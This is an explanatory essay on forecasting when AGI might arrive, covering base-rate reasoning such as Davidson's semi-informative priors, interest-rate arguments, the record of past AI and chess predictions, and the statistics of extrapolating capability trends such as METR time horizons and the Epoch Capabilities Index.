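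*Thoughts on short timelines* (2018) placed AI in a reference class of technologies that improve steadily with investment, as cars did in top speed and computers in power. It argued that AI had seen no breakthrough comparable to AlphaGo's victory at Go in 2016, and concluded that the chance of AGI within ten years was at most 1–2%. A commenter replied that the computing power behind the largest AI systems had been doubling every 3.5 months since 2012. Another expected that within a decade AI would solve high-school mathematics problems and write news articles that readers couldn't tell from a journalist's. Language models have since done both. The ten years run until late 2028, so the forecast is still open. But both sides could accept the reference class and still disagree about AGI, because it doesn't specify how fast AI is improving or how far it has to go.

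The same post warned against giving 10% to every dramatic event one feels ignorant about. Someone who gave 10% each to AGI, advanced nanotechnology, a major nuclear catastrophe, a collapse of the financial system and so on would end up nearly certain that something extraordinary would happen within ten years, and history doesn't support such confidence.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used several reference classes to estimate the probability of AGI. He asked what chance someone should have given AGI of arriving in the first year of AI research, knowing only how other ambitious projects had fared.

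| Reference class | Davidson's reasoning | First-year chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | Fields often succeed; 11 successes took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a conservative reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten such efforts exist, and fewer than one in twenty should succeed per decade | Below 1/100 |
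| Inventions that transformed work and society | Only about two have ever occurred | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Mathematicians settle an open one with a yearly chance of about 1/170 | About 1/170 |

Davidson called all four arguments weak. Mathematical conjectures have the best data, but developing AGI isn't much like proving a theorem. The list of successful fields leaves out the ones that failed. Davidson settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central guess of 1/300. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that the choice of reference classes greatly affects the final result.

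### From a first-year chance to a forecast

The first-year chance then has to be updated on the years in which nobody built AGI. Call it f. If f is 1/300, imagine having already watched 300 years, one of which brought AGI. After m real years without success, there are 300 + m years with one success among them, so the chance for the next year is 1/(300 + m). Now let

b = 1/f − 1 + m.

The chance that the next year fails is b/(b + 1), the chance that the year after also fails is (b + 1)/(b + 2), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together, everything cancels except b/(b + n), so the chance of success within n years is

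n / (b + n).

AI research began in earnest in 1956, so m is now about 70. With f = 1/300, b is 369, and the chance of AGI within ten years is 10/379, or about 2.6%.

| First-year chance f | AGI within 5 years | AGI within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 6.6% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 4.0% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 2.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The top row is Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for estimating the chance of an event when all one knows is how often it has happened. Its estimates for AGI are too high, and they depend on the unit of time. In 1956, it would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years if time were measured in years, and a 99% chance if time were measured in months. Davidson avoids both problems by choosing f from the record of other projects.

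If f was 1/300, seventy years of failure have lowered the yearly chance of AGI only to 1/370, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from seventy years without it. A forecast far below 1% for the next decade therefore has to come mostly from an initial belief that AGI was extremely hard to build.

Years are also a crude measure of effort. Davidson tried counting each 1% increase in total research work as one attempt, and then each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. Both were growing quickly, so the coming years would contain many attempts. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% counting years, 8% counting research and 15% counting computing power. After weighing these versions and reserving some probability for AGI being impossible, Davidson arrived at 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

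The calculation leaves out how capable AI has become. In 2020, counting years with f = 1/300 gave a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. The same calculation now gives 2.6%, because six more years have passed without AGI and only ten remain. In those six years AI went from writing passable paragraphs to proving open mathematical conjectures, but the formula counts them only as six years without AGI. Davidson acknowledged this omission, and in 2021 thought it made the near-term figures too high because the AI of the time was so far from AGI. That reason is much weaker now. Davidson meant the result as a starting probability, to be updated on evidence about how close AGI is.

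### Interest rates as a forecast

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed an outside view that doesn't need a class of past inventions. In January 2023 they argued that investors, who lose money when they are wrong, were not expecting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They looked at real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, and used a standard equation:

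r = ρ + σg

The real interest rate r depends on how much people discount the future (ρ, which includes the risk of dying), how strongly they prefer to spread their spending evenly over time (σ), and how fast they expect the economy to grow (g). People who expect AI to make them rich have less reason to save, and people who expect it to kill everyone have even less. In both cases people lend less and rates rise. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

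At the end of 2022, the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues calculated that the rate would have been about 13 percentage points higher if investors had thought transformative AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2027, and 6.5 points higher for a 50% chance by 2032. Real rates had never gone above 5% in their data. They concluded that either short timelines were very unlikely or markets were badly wrong, in which case people with short timelines could profit by betting that rates would rise.

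We can infer what investors think about AI from interest rates only if we know how savers would react to it, and several critics doubt that the equation gets this right. Nicholas Decker, in a reply in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), points out that growth can mean better goods as well as more of them. If a dollar will buy far better things after AGI, people may save more now, which would lower rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports a model by Caleb Maresca in which AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe loans drops to near zero.

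Others doubt that anyone has enough incentive to correct interest rates. Chow and colleagues preferred interest rates to share prices as evidence because high share prices could reflect only hopes that AI goes well, not fears of extinction. A commenter on their appendix, *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, replied that traders have good reason to find mispriced shares, but no analyst earns a living by working out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% so that a client can spend more now. Chow and colleagues think traders can profit if rates rise before AGI arrives, but this requires other savers to change their minds in time.

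Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term US yields fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks, mostly after releases that crowdsourced forecasters treated as good news about AI progress. Under the 2023 equation, this would mean investors had come to expect slower growth or a smaller risk of extinction, which would be an odd response to faster AI progress. Under Maresca's model, growing belief in AGI would produce roughly this fall. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields move in opposite directions after releases of open and closed models. If AGI could push rates either way, low rates are about as likely whether or not investors expect it, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1.

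### Rutherford, Szilard and Wilbur Wright

People who think AGI could arrive suddenly often point to inventions that experts thought were far off or impossible. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in the newspaper and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which would sustain itself if the atoms of some element released two neutrons each time they absorbed one. The first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, nine years after the speech.

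Rutherford took the inside view and was right about the methods he had in mind, since firing particles at atoms used far more energy than it released. But he mistakenly treated the methods he knew as the only possible ones. Szilard also took the inside view and had the correct mechanism, but knowing the mechanism didn't tell him when it would work. He spent years looking for a suitable element without finding one, and in December 1938 he asked the British Admiralty to withdraw his secret patent. That same month, chemists in Berlin found the evidence that uranium atoms split, and within weeks Szilard took back his request.

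In 1901, Wilbur Wright and his brother Orville tested a glider that produced about a third of the lift they had calculated, and Wilbur told Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers then built a wind tunnel, found that the published figures they had relied on were wrong, and flew a powered airplane in December 1903. Wilbur later said that the experience had made him distrust all his predictions. He knew as much about flight as anyone alive, but his forecast was off by a factor of about twenty because he assumed that the problem he was stuck on would stay hard.

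Davidson's formula would also have given the airplane low odds. Counting from 1799, when George Cayley sketched a fixed-wing aircraft, and using f = 1/300, it gives a 0.5% chance of success within two years of 1901 and 11% within fifty. A single outcome is weak evidence against a forecast, though, and people remember Rutherford and Wright because events proved them wrong so quickly. Optimists have been wrong too. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, the physicist presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that a way to control the release of fusion energy would be found within two decades, and no fusion power plant exists yet. These cases are a good reason not to put the chance of AGI near zero just because nobody can describe the remaining steps, but they don't justify putting it high.

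### When each view has the better claim

The outside view deserves more weight when there are many close precedents and forecasters are planning their own work. Kahneman's team met both conditions, and its expert couldn't name anything that set the team apart. The inside view deserves more weight when forecasters have a tested mechanism and can measure how much work remains. After the Chicago reactor ran, physicists who had watched it knew more about whether an atomic bomb was possible than they could have learned from any list of past inventions.

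AGI is between these cases. The available precedents are loose, and reasonable choices among them put the chance of AGI within ten years anywhere from about 1% to the mid-teens. People with long timelines can't rely on base rates alone, because base rates don't account for what AI can now do. People with short timelines have to explain why their estimates are so much higher. To reach even odds of AGI by 2036, they need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 37 if they start from 2.6%, or about 6 if they start from Davidson's compute-based estimate of 15%.

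People who forecast short timelines usually cite the pace of measured progress in AI. This evidence could justify a large move away from the base rate if the measurements track the abilities that AGI requires, and if similar trends have usually lasted as long as the forecast assumes.

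## How past predictions of human-level AI turned out

Researchers in the 1950s and 1960s made predictions about human-level AI that failed badly, as skeptics of short timelines often point out. But only a handful of people made those predictions, on very little evidence, and some skeptics were just as wrong about what computers would never do.

### What Simon, Newell and Minsky predicted

In 1957 Herbert Simon gave operations researchers a talk he had written with Allen Newell. The two were among the founders of AI research. The talk was published in 1958, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces much of it. Simon predicted that within ten years "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it, and that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". He also predicted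 that by then computers would write music that critics valued, and psychologists would express most of their theories in terms of computer programs.

Simon admitted that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". One had learned to tell a picture of an O from one of an A. Another, by Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw, found proofs of mathematical theorems. Others designed small electric motors, composed music or played a fair game of checkers, and several knew "the rudiments of chess". Simon based his ten-year prediction on these examples and on his sense of how fast the field was moving. Newell, Simon and Shaw's chess program took more than an hour over each move, according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes someone who had read about that program and laughed at the prediction, knowing "too much about chess" to believe it.

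In 1997, forty years after the talk, IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov and became the first computer to defeat a reigning world chess champion in a match. Computers now prove important theorems, but this also came decades after the deadline. Simon never conceded that the predictions had failed. In a 1998 email exchange with Rapaport, titled *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

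The inventor Ray Kurzweil also graded his own predictions more generously than outside judges did. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* included a set of predictions for 2009. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, split them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them. The volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true, which Armstrong and his coauthors thought impressive for such specific claims. One of Kurzweil's own reviews had counted 102 out of 108 as correct.

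Simon's most quoted prediction is that machines would "be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date it to a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser (2016) found that Simon had made it in 1960, so it seems to predict machines that could do any human work by 1980. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage expects people to keep an advantage in jobs that involve rough surroundings or face-to-face contact. But Simon was writing about comparative advantage, the principle that people specialize in what they do relatively best, so people could keep those jobs even if machines could do all of them. Simon apparently relied on a belief he had stated in 1957, that researchers had the beginnings of a theory of human problem solving and could program it.

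Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". As evidence, he cited early machines that played games or learned to play them, worked on abstract mathematics, and dealt with expressions in ordinary language. A generation is a vague deadline, and Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that many old long-range forecasts are too imprecise to score. But even if a generation is generously taken to mean thirty years, the deadline passed in 1997, when computers still couldn't do most of what people do.

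In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his first date. The 1962 guess rested on an analogy with animals and people. Good thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which nobody had done. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more, and one with Newton's only slightly more than that.

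Armstrong and colleagues argue that the founders' optimism was reasonable at first, though these forecasts look foolish now. They studied the 1955 proposal for the workshop at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name. The organizers asked for ten people and two months, and expected a significant advance on at least one of several problems, including language, abstraction and machines that improve themselves. They had built computers and had a record of turning hard problems into working models. Computers could already do calculations that had required highly skilled people, so it seemed likely that they would soon manage what any child can do, such as understanding a sentence. Those tasks turned out to be far harder than the calculations.

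The founders also had no idea how much computing power they would need. The IBM 701, which one of the Dartmouth organizers had designed, had about nine kilobytes of memory. In 1961 Minsky still thought it possible, though doubtful, that its successor, the IBM 704, could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas with more memory. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times as fast as the 704.

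### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, attacked AI research in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He described a pattern in which researchers had an early success, made lofty claims, ran into unexpected difficulties and ended up disappointed. They were treating success on a narrow task as a first step in continuous progress toward intelligence, when progress might stop just beyond that task. A 1982 *Fortune* article called this the "first-step fallacy" and explained that it can happen with programs that work by trying possibilities. Such a program can do well on a small problem, but a larger one can have too many possibilities for any computer to get through.

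The charge was mostly fair to the AI of its time. Dreyfus pointed out that people use context to interpret ambiguous sentences, and that the programs of 1965 had no comparable way to do so. A year later an advisory committee reported that no machine could translate general scientific text or was likely to soon, and the US government cancelled its funding for machine translation. Danny Hillis, who joined MIT's AI laboratory in the 1970s, recalled that its simple demonstrations "turned out to be just that". Muehlhauser expected to find Dreyfus's report poor but concluded that it was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Few AI researchers answered it, and those who did often misstated its claims.

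But Dreyfus went too far in attributing the problems he had correctly identified in the programs of 1965 to digital computers themselves. He wrote that AI might already be near its limit and that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines, which in the long run would require something other than digital computers. Armstrong and colleagues note that digital computers went on to beat everyone at chess and to win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

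Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a Dartmouth organizer, came closer in 1961. He thought that pattern recognition and translation might need a computer whose components worked in groups, with no single component having a simple, describable function. This fairly describes the neural networks behind today's AI, although they run on digital chips. Shannon thought inventing such a machine might require very penetrating insights, and in 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

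We can't use the first-step objection to tell in advance which early successes will lead further. Early language models did lead further, as developers made them far more capable largely by training bigger versions of similar designs. A reader in 1965 also had little reason to trust Dreyfus over the experts, as Armstrong and colleagues point out. Muehlhauser suspects that he might have believed Simon and Minsky after less than fifteen hours of reading but would have sided with Shannon after forty, though he admits he can't be sure because he knows how things turned out.

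### Chess and Go

The best record of early AI forecasts is in chess, where both optimists and pessimists named dates. In August 1968, at a conference in Edinburgh, John McCarthy of Stanford lost a friendly game to David Levy, the Scottish champion. McCarthy told Levy that a program would beat him within ten years. In Levy and Newborn's *The Levy Bet* (1982), Levy recalls offering to bet £500 against this. McCarthy accepted, and their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took half the bet.

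Levy won his bet with McCarthy. According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, he thought no program was good enough for a formal challenge match until 1977, and he beat CHESS 4.7 in Toronto in 1978. But in 1973 he had also written that he doubted a program would become an International Master, the rank below grandmaster, before 2000. The museum's *Endgame* reports that two machines from Carnegie Mellon University beat grandmasters in 1989. McCarthy's ten-year forecast was about ten years too short, while Levy was too pessimistic about later progress.

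Levy later made two forecasts of when a computer would beat the world champion. The online discussion *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993) gives both, citing a book Levy wrote with Monty Newborn. In 1986 Levy plotted the ratings of chess programs from 1967 to 1985, extended the trend and got 1994. In 1989, when 43 computer scientists and strong players gave estimates at a tournament in Canada, Levy's was 2014. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, three years after the date he got from the trend and seventeen years before his later estimate.

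| Forecast of a computer beating the world champion | Basis | Date given | Compared with 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Judgment | By 1967 | 30 years early |
| Levy, 1986 | Trend in program ratings | 1994 | 3 years early |
| 43 experts and players, 1989 | Judgment | Median about 2000 | 3 years late |
| Levy, 1989 | Judgment | 2014 | 17 years late |
| Kasparov, 1989 | Judgment | Never | Wrong |
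| Robert Hyatt, 1993 | Judgment | 2010–2020 | 13–23 years late |

The median expert prediction of when a computer would become world chess champion was as accurate as the trend line. However, the experts made their predictions three years closer to the event, and their accuracy came only from combining guesses that ranged from 1994 to never. In a magazine interview translated in *Chess and Computers*, Kasparov was asked whether a computer would one day be world champion and answered, "Ridiculous!"

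Robert Hyatt, who wrote the strong program Cray Blitz, had guessed 2000 in the survey. By 1993 he had moved his guess to 2010–2020 because he had spent years failing to teach his program when to keep an isolated passed pawn, which no enemy pawn can stop and no friendly pawn can defend. Hyatt knew more about this weakness than almost anyone, but he underestimated how far machines could get by searching more deeply.

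Levy's extrapolation had an advantage that forecasts of human-level AI lack. Chess ratings put people and machines on one scale, so the champion's rating told Levy where the line had to go. As Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, a player rated x points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400))

of the available points, or about 76% with a 200-point lead. Programs had also improved fairly steadily since the 1950s. Even so, the size of Levy's error depends on the milestone. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* puts the year when the highest machine rating passed the highest human rating at 2006, going by Swedish ratings of programs on standard hardware. Measured that way, Levy was twelve years early.

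After Deep Blue's win at chess, skeptics pointed to Go. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at the game. A typical Go position offers about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess. Looking four moves ahead therefore involves about four billion sequences in Go but only 1.5 million in chess, so Deep Blue's method of searching enormous numbers of positions could not work. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. It searched far fewer positions because it used neural networks, trained on human games and on games against itself, to pick out promising moves and judge positions. Like Rutherford on atomic power, Hut was right that the known method would not work but wrongly assumed that there would be no other. Being closer to the event helped only a little. Rémi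 Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed in 2014, two years before AlphaGo's win, that it would take about ten more years.

### The cluster at fifteen to twenty-five years

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tried to cover all past predictions rather than just the famous ones. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong converted each of these dates to a single year, using the midpoint when the predictor gave a range.

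Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. In the expert group, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 in the non-expert group. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts did no better than non-experts and that new predictions looked just like failed ones. They also found little support for the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

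Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each prediction was justified, in which "expert authority" meant roughly that it relied on an expert's unexplained opinion. Kurzweil, Good and three others were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by the predictor's field.

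| Group | Human-level AI 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The cluster remains mainly among people who work on AGI or write about the future. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* started with 95 entries, removed duplicates, survey summaries and repeated predictions by the same person, and added a few missing predictions, leaving 65. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. Surveys of similar people gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements, probably because people with a surprising view are more eager to announce it.

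Forecasters who keep predicting AGI in twenty years aren't necessarily guessing. Someone who thinks AGI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year should say every year that there is a 50% chance of AGI within the next twenty years. But they would have no grounds for naming a particular year with confidence, and they should lower the 3.4% as years pass without AGI.

### How widespread the optimism was

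Muehlhauser examined whether the famous quotations were typical of the field and found that writers often exaggerate the hype. The best-known example is a 1970 *Life* article that quotes Minsky as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contains plain errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Only five of the 65 dated forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists. Another 41 came from a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s or from one series of interviews in 2011–2012. Most early papers gave no timeline, and skeptics may have felt less need to publish one.

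The best evidence is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. Simon's view was therefore in the minority, at least by 1972. But 59% expected human-level AI by 2022, so most respondents were also too early.

Muehlhauser also found that the AI boom of the 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that captured specialists' knowledge of narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. People often cite the boom as a second round of failed AGI predictions. It did disappoint investors, but few people had promised them general intelligence. By then some of AI's founders had grown cautious. In 1977 McCarthy said that human-level AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years".

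### What the failures count for

Suppose prominent AI researchers had a 90% chance of announcing that AGI is near if it were, and a 60% chance if it weren't. Their announcements would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which would raise a 20% forecast to only 27%. The failed early predictions are a good reason to think the second figure is high. But an announcement would be evidence against AGI being near only if researchers were more likely to make one when AGI was far off than when it was near.

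The failed predictions also show that AGI was harder to build than Simon and Minsky thought. But Davidson's base rate already reflects the seventy years without AGI, so lowering it further because of these failures counts the same years twice. The failures are not independent either, because Simon, Minsky and McCarthy knew one another, watched the same few programs and assumed that what people find hard is hard for machines.

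Past predictions are a guide to a new one to the extent that they rest on the same kind of evidence. Someone who expects AGI soon because the latest model is astonishing is reasoning as Simon did in 1957, even though the models are now far more capable. Hyatt's reasoning in 1993 was like that of people who now expect AGI to take decades because current models have a flaw. Levy did better in 1986 by measuring how fast programs were improving and how far they had to go. Forecasters now have many measures of AI progress, but nobody knows what score on any of them would amount to AGI.

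## How a trend is extrapolated and how wrong it can be

People who extrapolate AI progress to AGI follow the same steps David Levy did with chess ratings in 1986. They pick a quantity and a scale, fit a curve to past measurements and extend it until it reaches a certain level. Each step requires a choice, and people who choose differently can get dates years apart from the same measurements.

### Choosing a quantity and a scale

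Most measurements of AI are benchmark scores, which can't go above 100%. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which they can't measure further progress. To address this, it built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI works out the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models tested on more than one of them, and gives models higher scores for doing well on the harder ones. METR avoids the ceiling by measuring a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes in 50% of attempts, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human.

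The forecaster then needs a scale for the vertical axis. On a plain scale, equal distances are equal differences. On a logarithmic scale they are equal ratios, so going from 1 to 2 covers the same distance as going from 50 to 100, and anything that grows by a constant percentage makes a straight line. Percentages can go on a log-odds scale:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the share of tasks a model gets right. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2, and 99% has 4.6. The step from 90% to 99% is slightly bigger in log-odds than the step from 50% to 90%, although it is less than a quarter as big in percentage points. That makes sense if errors are what matter, since going from 50% to 90% cuts errors to a fifth, and going from 90% to 99% cuts them to a tenth.

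### Choosing and fitting a curve

| Curve | Formula | How it grows |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | By the same amount every year |
| Exponential | y = A·e^(kt) | In proportion to its size, doubling every 0.69/k years |
| Logistic | y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))) | Almost exponentially at first, fastest at time t₀, then more and more slowly toward a ceiling L |
| Hyperbolic | y = A / (T − t) | In proportion to the square of its size, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, until it becomes infinite at time T |

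An exponential makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A logistic curve, also called a sigmoid or S-curve, makes a straight line on a log-odds scale if the quantity is measured as a share of its ceiling. A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity in a finite time, which no real quantity can do, so someone who uses one expects growth to keep speeding up until something outside the formula stops it.

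To fit a curve, a forecaster usually chooses the values of A, k and so on that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the measurements. If the gaps are measured on a plain scale, a miss of one hour counts the same whether the measured value was two hours or ten, so the largest measurements, which are usually the latest, dominate the fit. On a logarithmic scale, a miss of 20% counts the same at any size.

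The forecaster then extends the curve until it reaches a threshold Y. An exponential reaches Y at t = ln(Y/A)/k. The last step, which people often omit, is to say how wrong this date could be.

### Why early data can't tell curves apart

Compare the logistic curve 100/(1 + e^(−t)) with the exponential 100e^t.

| t | Logistic | Exponential | Exponential ÷ logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
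| −4 | 1.80 | 1.83 | 1.02 |
| −3 | 4.74 | 4.98 | 1.05 |
| −1 | 26.9 | 36.8 | 1.37 |
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 2 |
| 2 | 88 | 739 | 8.4 |

From t = −5 to t = −3 the quantity grows sevenfold, which would look like a well-established trend, but over that range the logistic and exponential curves never differ by more than about 5%. The logistic curve always falls short of the exponential by the fraction of the ceiling it has reached, so it is 5% lower at 5% of the ceiling and 50% lower at half the ceiling. Unless the measurements are very precise, nobody can detect a ceiling in the data until the quantity has reached a substantial fraction of it.

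Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models. The curve passed its steepest point on June 6, 2025. Its average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison was unfair, as they acknowledged, because they had fitted their curve to make that error small, while METR had fitted its exponential on a logarithmic scale. They also judged the curve on the same data they had fitted it to. They said they wanted to show that a plateau was plausible, not to make a rigorous forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) reports that the next model released didn't follow the curve, and compares the paper to the United Nations' repeated forecasts that falling birth rates were about to level off.

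Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which an AI's time horizon is the product of its basic ability and its reasoning, the ability to work through a problem in steps before answering. Each follows its own logistic curve. They proved that when several such curves level off one after another, their product keeps growing roughly exponentially, at a declining rate, until the last one levels off. If this is right, the trend lasts only as long as researchers keep finding advances comparable to reasoning, and no one can tell from past points on the graph whether they will.

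For a trend that nobody understands, Astral Codex Ten suggests Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that things last about as long again as they already have. If a trend has lasted m years, the chance that it ends within the next n years is n/(m + n). If the trend began in 2019, a common start date for the era of scaling up models, it was seven years old in 2026 and had a 2/9, or 22%, chance of ending within two years. If it began with the first reasoning models in September 2024, the chance was nearly 50%, so the result depends mostly on when one thinks the trend began.

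The forecast date depends heavily on the choice of curve. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that four curves fit METR's data about equally well on a logarithmic scale.

| Curve for the logarithm of the time horizon | Reaches one month | Reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential growth) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
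| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Curve with a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. The estimated date barely differed from the one implied by Moss's starting assumptions, so the data contained almost no information about when it would occur.

### How far off a forecast can be when the curve is right

Even a forecaster who has the right kind of curve can be badly wrong. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out by how much, using the costs of technologies such as transistors and solar panels. In their model, the logarithm of a cost, y, changes every year by an average amount μ plus a random shock n:

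y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + n

The shocks have a standard deviation of K, and they accumulate, because a bad year raises the starting point for every later year. The forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and adds it once for each of the τ years ahead. This can go wrong in two ways. The τ future shocks add a variance of K²τ. The estimate of μ also has a variance of K²/m, and projecting it τ years ahead multiplies this by τ². The total is

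error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m).

Future shocks and uncertainty about the slope contribute equally to the forecast error when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. For longer forecasts, uncertainty about the slope contributes more.

The price of solar panels fell by about 10% a year, with K about 0.15. The central forecast is therefore that the price in ten years will be about 37% of today's, but the reliability of this forecast depends on how long the record is.

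| Ten-year forecast of solar panel prices | 33 years of data | 5 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from future shocks | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Variance from the uncertain slope | 0.068 | 0.450 |
| Standard deviation of the log price | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| 95% range, as a share of today's price | 13% to 106% | 7% to 184% |
| Standard deviation in years of normal progress | 5.4 | 8.2 |

With 33 years of data, the forecaster can be fairly confident that prices will fall, but with five, a large rise is quite possible. Both ranges are too narrow, because they assume that the forecaster knows K. Estimating K from the same m years of data multiplies the expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 1.07 for 33 years and 2 for five. When Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, the squared errors were still about twice as large as the corrected formula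 predicted, because good years tended to follow good years and bad years bad ones. After they adjusted for this, the formula gave a 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

Reasoning models are little more than two years old. Extending their trend by ten years gives a variance of about K²(10 + 100/2), or 60K², and five sixths of this comes from uncertainty about the slope. Including older models would reduce that uncertainty, but only if the slope has stayed the same.

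### Epoch AI's test of rival curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the slope had changed. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark. The curves ranged from a single straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, the fastest. One curve between them, the "reasoning split", gave reasoning models and earlier models separate straight lines.

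Epoch AI tested each curve by fitting it to the early part of a data series, using at least four or five data points, and comparing its predictions with the later data. It then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main score was the typical error over the following six months. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, for instance by counting only models that set a new record, and checked whether leaving out a few points changed which curve predicted best.

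Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, and fitting a separate trend to reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. On the ECI, Epoch AI puts the rates at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The METR measure was the logarithm of the time horizon, so a faster rise in it means the horizon grew faster than exponentially. But several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on each measure, so the study couldn't determine the growth rate.

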